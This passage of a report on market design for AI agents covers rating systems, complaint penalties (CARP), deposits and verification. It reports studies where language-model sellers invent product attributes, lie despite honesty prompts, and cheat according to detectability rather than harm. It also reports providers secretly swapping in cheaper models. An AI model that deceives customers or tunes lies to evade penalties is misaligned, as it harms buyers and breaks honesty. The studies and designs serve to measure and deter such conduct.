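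Many of the agents knew that they had no real customers. TruthMarketTwin's prompts called the market a simulation, Erlei and Meub told their agents that the other players were AI, and Fable 5 reasoned that its customers were simulated. Agents might treat people better if they believed they were real, so these experiments may overstate how much agents would cheat real customers. But Andon Labs speculated that Fable 5 limited its misconduct based on how easily others could detect it rather than how much harm it did. If that is right, the model would also cheat real customers when it expected to get away with it.

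Suspicion can also make a model worse at business. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 treated customers' complaints as test questions and a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. The model placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

Poor calculation best explains cheating that brought no benefit. TruthMarketTwin's sellers left a third of their budgets unused and gave up sales to escape ratings that did them no harm. Better calculation wouldn't necessarily make such agents more honest. A seller that had worked out how that market operated would have ignored its ratings, misdescribed every unit and earned more than four times as much as the average seller.

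## Designing records, penalties and deposits

In most of those markets, an agent with a bad record lost little or no trade. A market's operator can make a bad record more damaging by changing what buyers see, how complaints affect ratings, and how much money a seller stands to lose.

### Showing buyers less

Buyers who can read every noisy review eventually work out that a seller is strategic, and the seller loses its reputation. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, found that a platform can prevent this if it sees all the reviews but publishes only a current rating from a limited set.

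If buyers see some chance that the seller is a commitment type, the platform can pick a rating system with an equilibrium in which the seller can always expect nearly its Stackelberg payoff, however long it has been trading. Mailath and Samuelson explain that a strategic seller delivers high quality while its rating is high, because a low rating brings a spell without trust. Such spells are rare. Buyers who see a high rating can't tell a committed seller from a strategic one, so the seller always has a reputation to protect.

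In return, buyers give up the chance to learn which sellers would stay honest if their incentives changed. The result is also weaker than the guarantee for full records, because it shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and bad ones may exist too. When everyone knows the seller's motives, hiding reviews can't improve on the payoffs possible with full records.

Buyers must also trust the platform. Ekmekci constructs other rating systems that help almost all buyers at the seller's expense, so the choice of system affects who gains. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that earns commissions and finds that the platform has an incentive to inflate ratings, though the reactions of buyers and sellers limit that incentive. Inflation is harder to notice when only the platform can read the reviews.

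A simpler design shows buyers only recent conduct. Pei notes that the Chinese marketplace TMall displays how many good and bad reviews a shop received in the last two weeks, while eBay displays those from the last few months. Pei's guarantee for short records doesn't apply to the running example, where the outcome can be much worse.

Mailath and Samuelson solve the running example for buyers who see only the previous delivery, using a simplified version of a 2011 model by Qingmin Liu. They assume that δ is above 1/2 and at least half of all sellers are the honest type. In their equilibrium, a strategic seller always cheats after a high-quality delivery. After a low-quality delivery, it delivers high quality half the time, and buyers trust the seller with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), or 44% when δ is 0.9.

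In the long run, this seller delivers low quality in two-thirds of rounds. Its discounted average payoff is exactly 2, the same as if it were always honest, while its buyers average 1, the same as if no buyer ever trusted it. The seller's reputation never wears off, but the seller rebuilds it only so that it can cheat again.

In *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) find a similar cycle when records are slightly longer. Buyers who can see a recent lapse know that the seller is opportunistic, yet they trust it more and more as it repairs its record. Once the lapse has dropped out of view, the seller cheats a buyer who sees only good conduct. A patient seller can expect nearly its Stackelberg payoff at every stage of this cycle, which full records don't guarantee.

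Limited records can also undermine temporary punishments. Suppose a platform keeps each breach on record for 12 months, and buyers are meant to avoid the seller for that long. A buyer who sees that the breach is nearly 12 months old has good reason to trust the seller, since another breach would restart the exclusion just as it was about to end. If buyers trust sellers in month 12, the exclusion lasts only 11 months. The same reasoning applies to month 11, and so on until no punishment remains.

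Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) proved in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* that exact records of limited length can't sustain trust in any equilibrium that survives small random differences in payoffs, but a vaguer record can. If buyers see only that a breach happened at some point in the past year, they can't pick out the sellers whose exclusion is about to end, so they avoid every seller with a breach on record, including some that would now behave well.

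Buyers can also share their records or keep them private. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) compared these options in a simulated market where 12 users' agents dealt with competing platforms, one of which exaggerated. Pooling all the users' records helped only early on. In rounds 201 to 400, the exaggerating platform's share of attention differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between shared and private records. Sharing matters more when each buyer meets a seller only a few times.

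### Penalties when some complaints are mistaken

Even with a well-designed record, a platform must decide how much each complaint should count. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a rule called CARP for platforms that can't check sellers' claims. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which the platform displays as zero to five stars. Reputation recovers part of the way towards 1 each round, and the platform then deducts

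P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is the level of complaints the platform ignores, c sets the overall severity, and λ makes the penalty grow with the seller's reputation.

The threshold τ protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of an honest seller's buyers complain by mistake, and its reputation recovers a fifth of the way towards 1 each round. If the platform deducted the full complaint rate from the seller's reputation each round, that reputation would settle at 0.75, or 3.75 stars. CARP's threshold in the experiments was 7.5%, so a 5% rate of mistaken complaints would not lower the seller's reputation. A platform can estimate the usual rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as honest sellers are the largest group.

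The λ term raises the penalty for highly rated sellers, because the researchers assume that buyers examine these sellers' claims less closely and so complain less often about the same lie. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as large for a top-rated seller as for one with no reputation. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a top-rated seller loses 0.46c and a seller with no reputation loses 0.1c. The platform can't tell from complaints alone how much less closely buyers examine the claims, so choosing λ is partly guesswork.

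The researchers first tried telling sellers to be honest. When the models were under pressure to win sales, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added to their listings were still false. Only one of the six wordings, a warning about the effect on reputation, made much difference, and only for two of the four models. Buyers run by language models preferred a listing with one invented feature to an honest listing for the same product at least 80% of the time.

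Under CARP, honest sellers kept 100% of their sales, compared with 91% under a flat penalty and 89% under CARP without its threshold. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the researchers knew the rate of mistaken complaints and set the threshold above it. A market where that rate varied between products would be a harder test. For all four models, CARP also produced the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers of the seven policies tested.

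### When a penalty needs a reminder

The sellers in that comparison also had a reminder called SPARC. After any round in which a seller's reputation fell, the seller received a short note, which never mentioned honesty, with instructions to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them.

In a separate experiment, sellers given a neutral prompt to reflect lied about as often with the penalty as without it. Replacing that prompt with SPARC and letting sellers remember its lesson cut the share of false claims by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without that memory, sellers started lying again once their reputation recovered.

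These results count against the theory's assumption about how agents respond to incentives. The sellers could see their ratings fall and were losing sales, but they didn't change their conduct until something prompted them to look for a cause. Explaining the penalty in every round wasn't enough. Models often wrote about correcting themselves, yet about half of their added claims were still false.

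The researchers conclude that SPARC works through self-interest, because sellers kept lying when there was no penalty for it. But those sellers never saw the SPARC note, since their reputation never fell. When the researchers showed a note in every round, sellers became honest even without a penalty for lying. Some of the effect may therefore come from models treating the note as a hint to be honest, which would be less reliable than models calculating lost sales.

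A platform can set penalties, but a seller's operator usually writes the seller's prompts. An operator that notices falling sales has a reason to add a reminder like SPARC, so a penalty might work through the operator even if the agent ignores it. CARP can also protect buyers by moving trade away from sellers with low ratings, even if no seller changes its conduct.

The four models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2024 and 2025, and the runs lasted only five or six rounds. Newer models might connect lies with lost sales on their own, especially over longer runs. They might also exploit the penalty threshold better. When the researchers told a model to lie only as much as it could without being penalized, it lied too much and lost its reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2.3% of buyers without penalty, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints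 were four times as common.

### The deposit rule

Ratings punish a seller only through its later sales. A deposit gives it something to lose at once. Suppose a seller posts a stake S and loses all of it if a buyer proves that it broke a promise. If cheating gains the seller g and the chance of proof is q, honesty is at least as good when

qS ≥ g.

In the running example g is 1, so the seller must stake 1 if buyers can always prove a breach and 10 if they can prove only one breach in ten. The same rule applies to the $8 warranties in TruthMarketTwin, which outweigh the $5 gain from overstating a low-quality product if buyers claim the stake at least 63% of the time.

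The discount factor δ doesn't appear in the condition, so the seller compares the same gain with the same expected loss however many sales it has left. A deposit can therefore keep a seller honest on its last sale, on an unusually large deal, or just before it changes its name, the cases where reputation is weakest.

Reputation can still reduce the deposit that a seller needs. For a deal m times the usual size, a seller that would also lose all future trust stays honest if

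S ≥ m/q − δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose the deal is 20 times the usual size and buyers can prove half of all breaches. To deter a breach on its own, the deposit would have to be 40. If δ is 0.9, the seller's future trade is worth 9, so a deposit of 31 is enough. *AME* (2026), which studies payments to contributors in generative AI markets, finds the same trade-off between stakes and future income.

Taking back the cheat's profit also reduces the deposit needed. The condition becomes S ≥ g(1 − q)/q, so when buyers can prove half of all breaches, the deposit must be at least equal to the gain instead of twice the gain. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply chains, recommends planning for the larger deposit when the platform can't recover the profit. It also warns that parties who cover for one another make breaches harder to prove, which raises the deposit needed.

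The rule depends on the seller losing its whole stake. Many blockchain services take only a fraction of the stake for each proven breach and let the seller continue. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, show that this partial penalty can deter a single breach but not repeated ones, because the stake shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same.

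In the running example, suppose buyers can prove half of all breaches and the platform takes half of the remaining stake each time. A stake of 4 makes a single breach unprofitable, since the seller loses 1 on average, which cancels the gain of 1. But a seller that always cheats gains 1 every round and can never lose more than 4 in total. To make constant cheating unprofitable, the stake must be at least 13 if δ is 0.9 and 103 if δ is 0.99. This kind of deposit therefore deters patient sellers less effectively, even though patience strengthens the deterrent effect of reputation.

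Shang and colleagues examined three services that pay outside providers to run AI models: EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. A provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model. They calculate that cheating once would be unprofitable on all three services, but that a provider that always cheated would earn about 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. These figures are based on the services' terms and price differences, not on observed cheating. Taking a provider's whole stake after one proven breach would remove that advantage.

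### Where deposits fail

A deposit is useless if nobody can prove the breach, because q is then zero. CoopEval's contracts outperformed its records partly because payments depended directly on what each agent did, but many commercial promises are harder to check. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested eight shopping assistants built on newer models. Software could check their claims about prices and totals against the catalogue, but checking product descriptions required another model's judgment. Two of the assistants were wrong more often on the claims that were harder to check. They invented about a quarter of the product attributes they described, while only about 3% of their numerical claims were false.

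A buyer may also lack evidence of what the seller promised. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent booking a hotel room within a fixed budget. The hotel's page gives a nightly rate but doesn't mention tax. Payment protocols record what the customer authorised the agent to spend, but only the agent's log shows what the hotel displayed. If the bill exceeds the budget, the hotel can dispute that log. A copy of the offer signed by the hotel would make the dispute easier to settle.

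False complaints are costly too. If buyers can win an honest seller's stake with probability f, the deposit condition becomes (q − f)S ≥ g. In the running example, if q is 10% and f is 5%, the stake must be 20 and the honest seller loses an average of 1 per sale. That is half its profit, and leaves it with only as much as it could earn by openly selling low quality.

One remedy is to make accusers post a deposit as well. In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), a design against collusion among robots, accusers lose their deposit if the system's manager rejects the report. If a successful complaint wins 20 and a false one succeeds 10% of the time, a deposit above about 2.2 makes false complaints unprofitable. But a buyer with a genuine complaint and the same 10% chance of proving it would also stay silent. The remedy works only when genuine complaints succeed much more often than false ones.

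Honest agents must also be able to afford the stake. Gatta and colleagues include the cost of tying up this money in their model. Take the earlier agent that earns a 5% fee on the money it handles and could steal all of it, and suppose that locking up a dollar for one round costs the agent one cent. Extending their calculation to breaches that aren't always provable gives these figures:

| Chance of proving theft | Stake needed, as a multiple of money handled | Cost to an honest agent, as a share of its fee |
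|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 19% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 39% |
| 20% | 5.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 10.6 | 211% |

If the chance of proof is below 20%, an honest agent loses money by posting the stake, so the deposit drives out the agents it should attract. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake can also lead an honest agent to put less effort into quality, because its business is worth less.

An agent without savings can build up a deposit from its earnings. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), people earn money by running AI models on their own computers. The system holds back recent pay for a fixed period, and a worker caught cheating loses that pay along with an entry bond. If the withheld pay covers ten jobs and cheating on a job gains less than the payment for it, reliably checking one job in ten is enough to deter cheating. New workers have no withheld pay, so the system checks them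 more often. These extra checks make a new name less valuable, as distrust of newcomers does, but the platform bears part of the cost because it runs them.

### Paying buyers for honest reports

Ratings, penalties and deposits all depend on buyers reporting what happened. Buyers may not bother, or may lie to help a friend or hurt a rival. One solution is to pay each buyer according to how well its report matches another buyer's report about the same seller.

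For example, suppose half of all sellers always deliver high quality and the other half always deliver low quality. As before, buyers have a good experience with 95% of high-quality deliveries and 20% of low-quality ones. If a buyer has a bad experience, there is a 76% chance that the next buyer will too. If the platform pays $1 for a match and other buyers report honestly, a buyer who has had a bad experience earns an average of 76 cents by reporting it honestly and 24 cents by lying.

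If 95% of sellers delivered high quality, a buyer with a bad experience would still see a 61% chance that the next buyer would have a good one, so a flat payment for matching the next buyer's report would reward lying about bad service. The platform would have to pay more for matching reports of bad service. Buyers could also collect the money by all reporting good service whatever happened, and an operator with many accounts could match its own reports.

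Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, point out a more basic limit of matching. It works when a seller treats all customers alike, as a web service does when it runs the same program for everyone. But a seller that chooses its effort for each customer can cheat one and serve the rest well. The cheated customer then expects the others to report good service, so an honest complaint earns less than a false report of good service. An agent that is honest on small orders and cheats on a large one creates this problem.

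Their alternative asks the seller first whether the service was good. The seller can admit that it failed and refund the customer. If the seller claims that the service was good and the customer disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the seller's reputation suffers and the customer pays a small fine. In the best equilibrium, the seller always makes an effort and admits accidental failures, because it would otherwise lose a repeat customer.

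In other equilibria, a customer may put up with occasional cheating because complaining leads to a fine or because no other provider is as cheap. Jurca and Faltings prove that better alternatives limit unreported cheating by making customers less tolerant. They also prove that a customer can limit it by building a reputation for complaining whenever the service is bad, despite the fine, because sellers then learn that cheating this customer is unprofitable. A buyer agent that deals with the same supplier every day could build such a reputation, but one that buys once would have little reason to pay the fine.

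### When verification helps buyers

A seller can also provide proof before the sale, so buyers have less need to rely on later complaints. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that sets a price for each buyer and a buyer's agent that decides whether to accept it. Each agent separately estimates what the product is worth to the buyer and follows limits its owner set in advance.

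These agents can fail to trade even if both are honest and follow the same rule. Suppose both must leave the buyer 20% of the product's value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $120 and asks for $96, while the buyer's agent estimates it at $100 and will pay at most $80. Proof that the seller followed the rule doesn't help, because the agents disagree about the value.

Xie therefore distinguishes proof of what the seller knows from proof of how it behaved. The buyer's agent may raise its own estimate and accept a higher price if the seller proves that its data suggest a value of $120. If the seller instead proves that it set the price by the rule it promised to follow, the buyer's agent can be sure that the seller didn't overcharge by breaking that rule.

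In one of Xie's examples, a product has a 30% chance of being worth 3 to the buyer and is otherwise worth 1. Without proof of conduct, the seller's agent sometimes asks for a price that only optimistic buyer agents accept, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on 25% of the value. With proof, the seller keeps to prices that every buyer agent accepts, and the buyer tells its agent to insist on only 5%. Xie's numbers imply that the share of meetings ending in a sale rises from 76% to 100%. The seller's average revenue rises from 0.85 to 1.04, and the buyer's average gain rises from 0.47 to 0.56.

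The buyer changes its policy only if the stricter policy costs it between about 0.220 and 0.228 to run, a narrow range around the 0.223 that Xie assumes. The seller's change is more robust, but it depends on how much goodwill a seller earns for restraint it can't prove. Xie assumes that unproven restraint earns 20% of the goodwill that proven restraint would. If the figure were above about 69%, the seller would restrain itself without any proof.

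Sellers may provide too little verification or too much, because a seller pays for proof as long as doing so raises its own profit, whatever the effect on others. Proof of conduct saves buyers from having to check and keeps them from rejecting good offers by mistake, so sellers tend to provide less of it than would be best for everyone. Proof of the seller's information can instead help the seller charge more for the same sale, which leaves buyers worse off even though what the seller proved is true.

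Buyers could pay for some of the missing proof themselves. *Paying to Know* (2026) argues that shopping agents will make small payments for verified facts about products, perhaps £3 to £5 in total before an expensive purchase. These payments would reward sellers and independent inspectors for information that mainly helps buyers. But a seller that sees an agent spend £5 on these facts learns that the buyer is serious, and could then ask for a higher price.
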